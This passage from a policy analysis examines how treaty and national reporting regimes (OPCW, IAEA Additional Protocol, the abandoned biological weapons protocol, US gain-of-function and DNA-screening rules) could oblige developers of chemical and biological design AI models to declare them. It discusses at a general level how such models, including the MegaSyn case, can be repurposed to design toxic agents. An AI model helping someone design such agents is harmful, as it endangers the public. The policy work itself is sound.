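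The office would fall under the system again if it handled a scheduled chemical. It would have to notify the British authority if it imported a gram of a Schedule 2 substance as a reference sample, and it would normally need a licence to obtain a Schedule 1 substance. It would not have to notify anyone about a model that could design any number of new nerve agents.

The ban would still apply, because the convention forbids developing chemical weapons as well as making them. Employees who used the model to design a poison for an attack could be breaking their country's law implementing the convention, depending on how that law was written. But no declaration would show this, because the convention creates no reporting duty for a company that works only on computers.

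### The OPCW's study of AI

The OPCW's Director-General asked a temporary working group of 15 experts from 14 countries to study how AI affects the convention. The group worked from January to December 2025, met in The Hague and Shanghai, and heard 26 presentations. Its terms of reference covered six technical subjects, from planning chemical syntheses to training inspectors, as well as signs of misuse and existing rules that might prevent it.

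In March 2026 the OPCW published the group's findings. Making a chemical weapon has always required practical knowledge gained in the laboratory, including why reactions fail and how to make larger quantities. The group found that AI tools can now do some of the work, such as choosing a route to a molecule and the conditions for each reaction. Some companies that offer these tools do not check who their customers are, and anyone can install and run the open-source ones at home.

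The group was also concerned about cloud laboratories, where the person who designs a molecule never handles a chemical. Governments have traditionally looked for weapons programmes by watching who buys ingredients and equipment. The group warned that these purchases may give "only a partial picture" if customers can order both the planning and the chemistry over the internet. It cites a RAND survey that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories, few enough for an authority to contact each of them.

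These findings are less alarming than they may appear. The group wrote that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research, and much of its evidence on misuse consists of reviews and warnings rather than experiments. It did not measure how much the tools would help an untrained person. The studies of novices described earlier are better evidence on this point, although they mostly concern biology.

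The group made 16 recommendations. Many concern the OPCW's own use of AI, including a secure chatbot for inspectors and virtual-reality training. Others deal with misuse. Three of these do not create a reporting duty, but the OPCW's work on them could support one.

#### A list of software vendors

The group recommended that the Secretariat keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI tools that plan chemical syntheses, with special attention to tools the public can use without an identity check. The list could record how customers get access and which safeguards each vendor has. The OPCW would then contact the vendors, explain the risks and encourage better controls, such as verifying customers, blocking attempts to design prohibited chemicals, and testing models for dangerous abilities before release.

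OPCW staff would compile the list themselves, so it would be cheap and quick to start, and vendors would not have to file anything. But the list would cover only companies that sell or publish software. It would miss the imaginary design office, which does neither, and in-house software such as MegaSyn. As with the index of biological tools, the OPCW would have to be careful about who could read the list.

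#### Indicators of misuse

A second document would help national authorities to recognise when someone is misusing AI. The group suggested looking for:

- people acquiring or making toxic or scheduled chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate reason;
- unusual patterns of queries on synthesis-planning platforms;
- anonymous connections used for sensitive queries;
- rapid work on new ingredients without a clear commercial or scientific purpose.

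Member states' experts might develop the list in workshops, and the OPCW would revise it as technology changed.

Most of these signs need context to interpret. Trying many new compounds quickly, for example, is a normal use of drug discovery software. The vendor can see the queries but may not know the customer's business. The national authority may know this but cannot see the queries, so the two would have to combine what they know. The group did not propose requiring vendors to report suspicious customers to authorities.

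A list of indicators would still be useful. Ekins recognised a request for help with a chemical weapon without one, but a young employee at a software company might not know that a certain set of innocent-looking questions should be checked, or whom to call.

#### Reading the declarations

The most detailed proposal would use AI to help the OPCW process its paperwork. Nearly a third of the roughly 90 states that send declarations do not use a standard format. Some send printed or handwritten pages. Declarations range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages and may be in any of six languages. Staff type the contents of the non-standard ones into a database. Older files are kept in paper archives or as poor scans.

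As a result, the Secretariat cannot easily search its data for oddities. If one country declares exporting 50 tonnes of a chemical to its neighbour, and the neighbour declares importing only 30, the difference needs explaining. The group thought a searchable database would make such mismatches much easier to find.

The system would convert each declaration into text, translate it, extract the figures and store them, and a human expert would approve every record. It would have to leave mistakes uncorrected, because a wrong figure is part of what the state declared and may be what an inspector needs to see. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already has similar tools on computers without an internet connection. The group advised the OPCW to begin with a small trial.

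Anyone designing a new reporting duty can avoid this problem, which the OPCW is trying to fix in its third decade. A compulsory electronic form introduced in the organisation's first decade might have prevented it.

#### A map of dangerous molecules

Thousands of molecules similar to known warfare agents may be as deadly but fall outside present controls. The group also recommended that the Secretariat explore using AI to map these molecules and to find ways of making warfare agents that would evade the schedules. This recommendation deserves more debate than it seems to have had. The work could help the OPCW prepare detectors and spot gaps in its lists, but it would also repeat the 2021 experiment on a larger scale and store the results at an organisation that attackers regularly try to break into. The group discusses security at length in connection with declarations, but a leak of the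 map would do more damage.

### Does any of this oblige developers to declare their models?

The OPCW's Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence addressed all 16 of its recommendations to the OPCW and its member states. None proposes that developers declare models, test results or suspicious users. The group wrote that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, but thought it could contribute to certification standards and take part in other bodies' discussions. In its slides, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), the group described its assessment as purely scientific and technical and left political questions to the Director-General and the member states.

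Those states have responded politely, but not all have been eager. At the Executive Council in March 2026, the European Union (2026) welcomed the findings and asked that outside experts and civil society be involved in the next steps. Germany's representative, Korczynski (2026), praised the 16 recommendations, welcomed a new post for an AI adviser and looked forward to concrete action. India (2026) only took note of them. It wanted member states to consult first, and raised the issues of cost, data security and the effect on the Secretariat's other priorities. At that point, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had not formally adopted the report, and the Director-General had not yet endorsed it.

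### The case for reporting to the OPCW

Some people outside the organisation want it to go further. In November 2025, Kiyaei and Roul called for "proactive measures" under the convention against threats from AI (*NGO Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons*, 2025).

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, argues that AI companies are hiring people to do work much like an international inspector's. Anthropic advertised for a manager to handle policy on chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job. These employees would assess whether a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent. But they answer to a company in a competitive market, which can overrule or dismiss them. The OPCW, which has 193 member states and long experience with chemical weapons, cannot require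 a company to show it any test results.

Sofi proposes requiring AI companies to submit their evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. The companies would also have permanent channels to institutions such as the OPCW. He adds that developers have concentrated on pandemics and given less systematic attention to chemical attacks, which are easier to carry out. A body that deals only with chemistry would be less likely to neglect chemical attacks.

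Developers could report such evaluations through the convention's existing reporting chain without much change to it. The national authority would check a developer's answers and send the OPCW a summary, as it does with a factory's tonnage, but keep the most sensitive details to itself. Governments could start by passing their own laws, before the OPCW's members had agreed on anything.

However, Sofi writes about the largest AI companies, and the imaginary design office is not one of them. An authority that received only chatbot evaluations would learn nothing about that office. To cover specialist software, each country would need a trigger for chemical design models that is as easy to apply as a weight in tonnes. Nobody has yet proposed one that works as well.

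### What stands in the way

The OPCW's staff specialise in chemistry, so the working group recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers. The organisation would also take on new duties while struggling to pay for its existing ones. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reported in October that the United States had stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

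The OPCW also could not start investigating AI companies on its own initiative. When reports of chemical attacks came from Sudan, the Director-General told the Council that the Secretariat had no authority to act without a properly supported request from its members. Those members would have to agree to a new mandate, which is harder than it used to be. China Daily (2025) reported that a senior Chinese diplomat, Wang Daxue, complained in November 2025 that politics was eroding the OPCW's tradition of deciding by consensus and that members now called for votes too readily. Other members may blame different countries for the divisions, but such divisions would hinder a proposal to inspect American or Chinese AI companies.

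A smaller gap is that four countries are not parties to the convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The convention can limit what these countries buy, because its members may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with them. But it does not restrict their access to an AI model that a university in a member country has published online.

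## Declaring research under the nuclear and biological treaties

An office that designs molecules but makes none has nothing to declare under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Nuclear inspectors once faced a similar gap, because states did not have to report research that used no nuclear material. In 1997 an agreement called the Additional Protocol closed much of that gap, even for some research done entirely on computers. Governments were negotiating declarations and visits for biology in the same years, but gave up in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. American pharmaceutical companies had opposed important parts of it.

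### How Iraq hid a weapons programme

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. These checks are called safeguards. Their designers concentrated on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them was the main obstacle to building a bomb.

Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers there, and its inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) explains why earlier inspections had missed it. Iraq had declared three facilities at its Tuwaitha research centre: two research reactors and a laboratory that made fuel. Its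 scientists did secret work in other buildings on the site, some of them next door to buildings that inspectors visited. The inspectors had no routine right to enter the undeclared buildings.

Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but the rules did not require it to report every part of its nuclear programme. It did not have to report the workshops that made and tested parts for uranium enrichment machines, because they used no nuclear material, although their specialised equipment would have revealed the programme. Iraq also had no firm duty to report a new nuclear plant until 180 days before putting nuclear material into it, and several large plants had not reached that stage.

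The IAEA could already request a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but people had come to see this as a confrontational step that required compelling evidence. At least one government suspected one of the secret sites before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the IAEA could have followed up even if that government had shared its suspicion.

A declaration can be correct, in that inspectors find everything listed in it, but still incomplete. The old system was good at checking correctness but did little to check completeness. Inspections in North Korea soon showed that physical evidence could help check completeness too. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors analysed samples of the plutonium and swabs from surfaces in the plant where workers had handled it, and the results pointed to several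 operations.

### Which research a state must declare

The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) is the template for the agreements that individual states sign. It requires a state to describe research related to the nuclear fuel cycle even if the work involves no nuclear material. The fuel cycle includes converting and enriching uranium, making fuel, running reactors, reprocessing used fuel to separate plutonium, and processing some of the most hazardous waste. The duty covers research that the state funds, authorises or controls, or that someone carries out on its behalf, anywhere in the world.

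The state gives only a general description of each project and its location. It files the first declaration within 180 days of the protocol coming into force, and an update by 15 May each year, even if only to confirm that nothing has changed. It must also describe its approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, including planned research.

The definition excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". It also leaves out research on medical and agricultural applications, on health and environmental effects, and on a few other subjects. States found it hard to tell where basic research ended, so IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggests two questions:

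1. Would the research, if successful, have a direct application?
2. Would that application relate directly to developing one of the listed parts of the fuel cycle?

If both answers are yes, the state should declare the project. The guidelines give examples that show how this works.

| Research project | Declare it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring reaction rates to develop a reprocessing method | Yes | The application is part of the fuel cycle |
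| Similar chemistry, to recover an isotope for medical use | No | The application is medical |
| Simulating on a computer how fuel changes inside a reactor | Yes | Computer studies count if they help to develop a listed process |
| Designing systems to prevent reactor accidents | Yes | Safety is part of developing a reactor |
| Studying the long-term health effects of low radiation doses | No | The definition excludes health effects |

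The simulation comes from a sample declaration by an imaginary country, Ruritania. One paragraph lists the university department, the project number, the sponsors, the program's purpose and the expected completion date. In the sample update, dated the following May, the researchers have found gaps in the available data and extended the project. Ruritania does not hand over the code. If Ruritania stopped the project, it would submit one final report.

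A drug company could describe a chemical design model in much the same way, probably in an hour or two. But the nuclear definition would be a poor way to decide which models the company should describe. Nuclear negotiators could exempt medicine because most medical research with isotopes has little to do with making bomb material. In drug discovery, the same exemption would leave out MegaSyn and nearly every other model.

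The second question has the same weakness because its answer depends on what the researchers intend. A version for chemical design models would need factual questions like those suggested earlier, such as whether users can change what a model rewards.

### Why private research got a weaker rule

The IAEA's first draft would have required states to report all relevant research they knew about, whoever carried it out. Governments resisted, according to the second volume of the negotiating history (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010). Germany pointed out that many companies and scientific bodies planned and paid for nuclear research, and that most of it needed no registration or licence from the state. Japan said that governments usually could not obtain such information from private companies or guarantee that it was correct. Egypt and Slovakia wanted no reporting at all on research that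 did not involve nuclear material.

Some governments proposed making the duty subject to their national laws. IAEA officials replied that a state could then pass laws that made the protocol meaningless. They argued that a state joining a treaty should change its laws to comply with it.

The negotiators eventually wrote separate rules for research that involves the state and research that is purely private. A state must report research it is involved in, on any part of the nuclear fuel cycle. It must make "every reasonable effort" to report private research, but only on enrichment, reprocessing and the processing of certain waste. The United States and most other speakers had opposed a separate rule for private research. Mexico warned that the "reasonable effort" wording could create loopholes, while Britain and the chairman insisted that it implied a serious effort.

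Companies and universities build most AI for drug discovery, so an international agreement copied from this one would put many of them under the weaker rule. A national law could avoid the problem by placing the duty directly on the developer. Germany objected that governments lacked the power to demand the information, but a parliament can grant that power.

### How inspectors follow up

The Additional Protocol forbids the IAEA to check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Inspectors may visit places of their choice on a declared nuclear site to make sure that nothing is missing from the declaration. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice. To see another building on a site they are already inspecting, they can shorten the notice to two hours, or less in exceptional cases.

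IAEA inspectors need a reason to visit a research laboratory elsewhere, such as a question about the state's declaration or an inconsistency in it. The state first gets a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. If it cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

Suppose a state declares a computer study of a new enrichment method at a university. Another state then reports exporting specialised enrichment equipment to the same university, which has no obvious need for it in a computer study. The IAEA asks for an explanation, and if the answer is unconvincing, it can ask to visit. Though only a paragraph long, the declaration is useful because it gives the IAEA something to compare with the export report.

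At the university, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, and examine production and shipping records. The protocol does not list searching computers or running programs, although the IAEA's board can approve further "objective measures". If the university had only run simulations, the inspectors could confirm little more than that the department existed and had no suspicious equipment.

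A state can ask for "managed access" to protect trade secrets or information that would help someone build a weapon. The arrangements may limit what inspectors see, but must not prevent them from resolving the question they came to investigate. The IAEA must protect the commercial secrets it learns and tell the state the results of its enquiries.

This procedure would suit AI developers better than routine inspections would. An authority could collect short descriptions from many companies and question only those whose answers conflicted with other evidence. For example, it might question a company that declared a model for predicting side effects but had ordered unusual chemicals. But the authority would need that other evidence, and a company that did all its work on its own computers might generate none.

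### Coverage, and states that stay outside

On 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements (about three-quarters) also had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The protocol is voluntary, and joining can take a long time. The IAEA board approved Algeria's protocol in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024). At that time, Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counted 47 states with full safeguards but no protocol.

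Even when a state cooperates, the IAEA needs time to establish that its declaration is complete. The agency has concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". It is still evaluating 63 others that have both full safeguards and a protocol, according to an EU statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

The gap that Iraq exploited could also reappear in Saudi Arabia. The country's proposed nuclear deal with the United States would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

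No agreement helps much if a state stops cooperating. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told its board that the agency had received no information from Iran about the status of its declared nuclear material or facilities, and had no access to those facilities. The Jerusalem Post reported that this had been the case since at least June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

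### The attempt to verify the ban on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded a secret weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed vaccines and medicines. Iraq presented its main biological weapons plant as a factory for animal feed. Both cases suggested that declarations would have to cover civilian laboratories and factories as well as military ones.

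In 1994 the convention's members set up an Ad Hoc Group, which began work in January 1995. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, presented a compromise text of about 200 pages in the spring of 2001. States would have declared their past weapons programmes once. Every year they would also have declared:

- programmes to defend against biological weapons;
- laboratories with the highest level of containment, and some with the next level down;
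- certain work with listed pathogens and toxins;
- vaccine plants and some other production facilities.

A new international organisation would have received the declarations and visited some of the declared sites. It would have chosen most of these sites at random, so a visit would not have implied an accusation. The visits would have been short and announced in advance, and the host would have decided how much the visitors saw. If a declaration was unclear or seemed to omit a site, members could have asked for clarification, which might have led to a visit. A member that suspected a violation could have requested a full investigation, subject to approval by a council of member states.

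### What the United States and the drug companies objected to

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the text. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons. He also thought it would put national security and confidential business information at risk, and that no redrafting could solve these problems. The group could not agree on how to continue. At a conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the negotiations never resumed.

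The main American pharmaceutical association, PhRMA, had argued against random visits for years, though it accepted that inspectors should be able to investigate a specific, well-supported allegation. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe that makes its product and the conditions in which the microbe grows best, so a visitor who left with a few living cells might obtain the whole manufacturing process.

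The companies also feared being falsely suspected of weapons work. A vaccine plant may contain dangerous microbes, large fermenters and drying equipment, all of which a weapons programme could use. An inexperienced or hostile visitor might report these as signs of a weapons programme, and the company would find it hard to disprove the claim. American companies had some experience of such visits. In 1994 Russian officials visited Pfizer sites in the United States under an arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States. One of the sites, in Indiana, had begun as a biological weapons plant during the Second World War.

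Supporters of the protocol replied that the host could cover equipment, refuse to give samples and keep visitors out of sensitive rooms. Drug factories already admitted government inspectors to check the quality of medicines, and several governments had held practice visits without losing secrets. The companies answered that a national drug inspector looks for different things and faces punishment at home for leaking what a company shows them. An international team might include people from countries with competing industries.

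The American complaints that visits would be too weak to find a weapons programme and that they could expose a company's secrets can both be right. A visitor might notice an unusual piece of equipment that would interest a competitor and still be unable to tell whether the plant had made a weapon the month before. More access would have improved the chances of detecting a violation but also increased the commercial risk.

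The protocol's supporters answered the charge of weakness by arguing that visits would make cheating harder, even if two days were not enough to prove that a site was innocent. A state that cheated at a large declared plant would run some risk of awkward questions. To avoid that risk, it would have to build a secret plant, which might attract the attention of intelligence agencies. The protocol was never tried, so how much it would have deterred anyone is unknown.

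The national security objection also deserves some scepticism. In September 2001 American journalists revealed several secret biodefence projects that the United States had left out of its voluntary declarations. Other countries cannot easily tell such a project from preparations for an attack, even though a government may have good reasons to hide its defences.

Chemical design models raise both of the companies' concerns. Anyone who copies a model's file has the whole asset, as with the microbe. A toxicity predictor is trained on data about many poisons, so an outsider might mistake ordinary safety work for weapons research. It would be safer for an authority to ask the company questions, or watch it run agreed tests on its own machines, than to collect copies of the models.

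### The voluntary declarations that remain

Since 1987 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have had a voluntary system of yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures. The declarations cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, national laws, past weapons programmes and plants that make vaccines for people. They do not cover most other drug factories, and no international body checks what members declare.

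Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, give the participation figures for the convention's 189 members.

| Declarations submitted since 2020 | States | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 60 | 32% |
| In some years | 76 | 40% |
| None | 53 | 28% |

By mid-2025, 35 states had never submitted a declaration. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps mainly to a lack of staff and administrative continuity, and less to political resistance. One official often has to collect information from health, research, customs and police authorities without controlling any of them. This explanation is plausible for states that report in some years and not in others. But states also face no penalty for missing a year, which makes the form easier to neglect.

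Compulsory reporting can achieve a much higher submission rate, at least for a first report. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to adopt controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Of 193 states, 185 have submitted the initial report it requires, but only 124 have sent further information. The resolution sets no yearly deadline for updates.

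A country's participation also doesn't show that it is being honest. The Soviet Union submitted declarations in the late 1980s while Biopreparat was working on biological weapons, but its answers included little about that programme, which mattered most. An unverified form may still help if other countries can compare it with what they know.

### Where the talks stand in 2026

As of March 2026, the convention still had no standing verification mechanism. In 2022, its members set up a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. The group held its sixth session in August 2025. The next review conference is due by 2027.

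The United States changed its tone in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention and develop an AI system to verify compliance. Smith and colleagues describe such ideas as "largely untested" and in some cases politically contentious. They see nearer-term uses in paperwork, such as extracting facts from scanned declarations or finding contradictions in a form before a state submits it. No state had yet used AI for this purpose. Software could make reporting easier, but it cannot establish that a state has declared every laboratory.

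### Materials, microbes and files

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, seal a container and return to see whether anyone has opened it. In 2025 the IAEA checked more than 24,000 seals, operated nearly 1,400 cameras and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Counting material helps much less in biology, because a small vial of bacteria can grow into a large quantity within days and its owner can destroy the culture before a visit. A declared quantity is therefore weak evidence of what a laboratory could produce.

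Models are even harder to count. A developer could register a hash, a short digital fingerprint calculated from a file. If an inspector later calculated the same hash from the company's file, that file would almost certainly be the declared model. The match would confirm what the company had declared, but it would not show whether the company had another model or whether an employee had taken a copy home.

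Physical traces also reveal less about AI development than about nuclear work. Particles on a surface contradicted North Korea's account years after the event, whereas training a small chemical design model may leave only a modest electricity bill and some logs that the developer can delete. Traces become more useful once someone tries to make a molecule, because laboratories increasingly keep digital records of entry, equipment use and stock. An authority investigating a suspicious company might learn more from these records than from the model.

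### How many places there are to watch

The negotiators of the Additional Protocol had to limit what they asked for, even though most nuclear plants are large, expensive and already regulated by governments. They required states to report the manufacture and export of certain equipment, but Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the lists contain no dual-use items. The protocol thus avoided the kind of equipment that causes the most difficulty in biology, such as fermenters, but a biological list without dual-use items would be almost empty.

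AI tools are spreading faster than the technologies covered by the nuclear and biological treaties. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which almost as many AI-enabled biological tools appeared in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Of the 57 advanced tools examined closely in the survey, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. A count of developers leaves out people who only download a tool, although any of them could adapt it.

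The nuclear experience therefore supports a narrow list of reportable subjects with selective follow-up more than it supports making everyone who uses AI report. An authority could ask for reports on a few hazardous capabilities, much as the nuclear rule for private research focuses on enrichment, reprocessing and waste. The authority would miss some projects, but it would have time to read the reports it received.

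### What companies stood to gain

Safeguards give the nuclear industry access to trade. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may export specialised nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if safeguards will apply to the material that the equipment processes or produces. A company that wants to buy a reactor from abroad therefore has a reason to want its country to accept safeguards. Chemical companies had a similar interest in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade with countries outside it.

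Drug companies could sell medicines almost everywhere without a biological protocol, so visits under it meant costs and risks with little commercial return. AI developers in the same industry would probably see a reporting duty similarly unless it brought them something they wanted, such as quicker access to restricted data. A national government depends less on their goodwill than treaty negotiators did, because it can make the duty law. But it still needs accurate answers, and companies that expect only trouble from reporting will tell the authority as little as they can.

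Industry and the nature of microbes only partly explain why the biological negotiations failed. Rosenthal and colleagues consider American leadership essential to the success of the nuclear negotiations, and American opposition ended the biological ones. The discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had also shocked governments into accepting nuclear checks that many would have refused a few years earlier. Biopreparat might have had the same effect on biology, but most of what the world learned about it came out after the Soviet Union had collapsed, when Russia was promising to end the programme. Nothing comparable has been uncovered in AI drug discovery, where the best-known case is still an experiment that its own authors published.

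## Reports from pathogen laboratories and suppliers of synthetic DNA

After talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons failed in 2001, national governments remained responsible for overseeing pathogen research. The United States relies mainly on conditions in research grants. Federally funded scientists must have risky experiments reviewed, and a November 2026 policy will also restrict where they can buy synthetic DNA. Both rules apply near the point where a design is turned into a microbe or toxin.

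Private laboratories have far fewer obligations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the only federal biosafety and biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties are those of the Federal Select Agent Program. Laboratories that hold any of the dangerous microbes or toxins on the programme's list must report any theft, loss or release, regardless of who funds the work.

### From listed agents to dangerous outcomes

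A new federal policy on dual-use research was due to start on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy. Universities had already written procedures for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out.

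The order also suspended federally funded work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months later.

The new policy moves from a list of agents to a list of outcomes. It covers almost any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment. Research is dangerous gain-of-function if it could seriously harm society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes:

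- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a population more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Federal money may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. It may fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of these outcomes, only if an outside review first finds that the project does not meet the full definition.

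Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), an experiment has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". The policy describes this as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones. It is a single standard, but it still depends on judgement, and it is as open to dispute as the older test of what scientists "reasonably anticipated".

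A list of outcomes covers new organisms that no list of agents would include, but it may also cover much useful work. Infectious disease specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warned that limiting carefully regulated experiments could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

### Who reviews a project, and who hears about it

The scientist leading a project first assesses whether the work meets either definition. Every application for federal life-sciences funding must include a written statement of whether it does, and an official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If the work might meet a definition, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps the scientist weigh its risks and benefits.

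If the agency is considering funding the project, it sends a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risk to a national review body. That body should give its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 days in urgent cases. The policy calls it an "independent third-party" body, although the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. The required fields of expertise include microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement but not AI, though the body may add other fields.

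These steps produce several different reports.

| What someone must report | Who reports it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a proposed project meets either definition | Lead scientist and institution | Funding agency | With each application |
| Work under way that may have become dangerous gain-of-function | Lead scientist, after stopping the work | Institution and funding agency | Within 24 hours |
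| Dangerous or potentially dangerous work paid for by others | Institution | Its main federal life-sciences funder | Every year |
| Projects that the national body reviewed | Funding agencies | White House officials | Every year |
| The national body's recommendations | The body itself | The public | Every year |

The yearly report on work without federal funding matters most for drug companies, because the policy counts companies as research institutions. A company that accepts even one federal grant for life-sciences research must also declare its privately funded work on dangerous pathogens. The government treats these declarations as confidential business information where appropriate. A company that takes no federal money does not have to declare anything, but the policy encourages it to set up similar oversight. Under the policy, failing to do so could affect later applications for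 grants and contracts.

The designers also thought about wrong answers. The national body may each year audit up to 25% of the statements in which scientists said that their work was not dangerous. If it used the full allowance and chose at random, a mistaken "no" would have a one-in-four chance of being examined. For a laboratory that filed four mistaken statements, the chance that the auditors would pick at least one is

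1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 0.68

or about two in three. Audits of this kind would help with the problem that the MegaSyn case exposed. A scientist who has never thought about misuse will sincerely answer "no", and checking only the "yes" answers would never reveal the mistake. The 2024 proposal on AI reporting contained nothing similar.

A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. These penalties can apply even when a scientist simply fails to recognise that an experiment has become dangerous. This gives researchers a strong reason to stay alert, but also a reason to report anything remotely doubtful, which would leave reviewers less time for serious cases.

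The system is still being built. The policy set deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the national body and 17 November for guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to appoint their committees and contact officials. The 2025 suspension continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review arrangements are in place.

### How the policy treats models and other computer work

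One paragraph of the policy deals with work done on computers, and it has three parts.

1. If a proposal includes plans to create or modify a biological agent that meets either definition, the policy applies even when the plans came from computer work.
2. Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". This covers the development of models and software, and their use to design new forms of biological agents. An entity of concern is a country, institution or person on a government list.
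3. OSTP will convene a group of federal agencies to follow developments where biology and AI meet, including research done only on computers.

Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to train a model that designs new variants of a virus. The policy does not prohibit the training or the designs. If the team then asks for money to make one of the variants, it must state whether that work could be dangerous, and the review begins. A second team that downloaded the model and planned to make the same variant with federal money would face the same review.

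Research that is "not prohibited" under the policy is not necessarily exempt from its duties. The policy counts bioinformatics and pharmaceutical research as life-sciences research, and institutions must compare all their life-sciences research with the definitions. The university team would therefore probably have to file a statement about its model. But the definitions concern research "with a biological agent", which a model is not, so the team could truthfully answer "no". The agency would learn hardly anything about the model from that statement.

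The monitoring group has no obvious way to fill this gap. The policy does not require developers to send it anything, so it would learn about models that companies keep private only if those companies volunteered the information.

The policy also covers little chemistry. Toxins from living things count as biological agents, but synthetic nerve agents such as VX do not. If Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had run its 2021 test under the current policy, it would have had no dangerous gain-of-function research to report, even with a federal grant.

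### How a supplier checks an order for DNA

A laboratory can order a gene online from a company that makes DNA to specification. Some laboratories now make their own DNA with a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that assembles it from a digital file. In both cases, someone other than the AI developer can look at the design before the DNA is made.

Gene-synthesis companies began checking orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace the practice to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private developers wrote screening software for the companies to use. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, later agreed on a common procedure for checking sequences and customers.

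The government issued guidance and then, in 2024, made screening a condition of federal research funding. Suppliers largely attested to their own compliance with the 2024 rules. They had to screen orders and customers, keep records, protect their data and report orders that might not be legitimate, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

The White House replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) describe a more formal system that will work roughly as follows.

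1. A scientist with federal life-sciences funding chooses a supplier from a public list. The health department keeps the list, together with the agriculture department.
2. The supplier verifies who the customer is.
3. Every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units or "letters" of DNA, goes through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. The service looks for "sequences of concern", meaning stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
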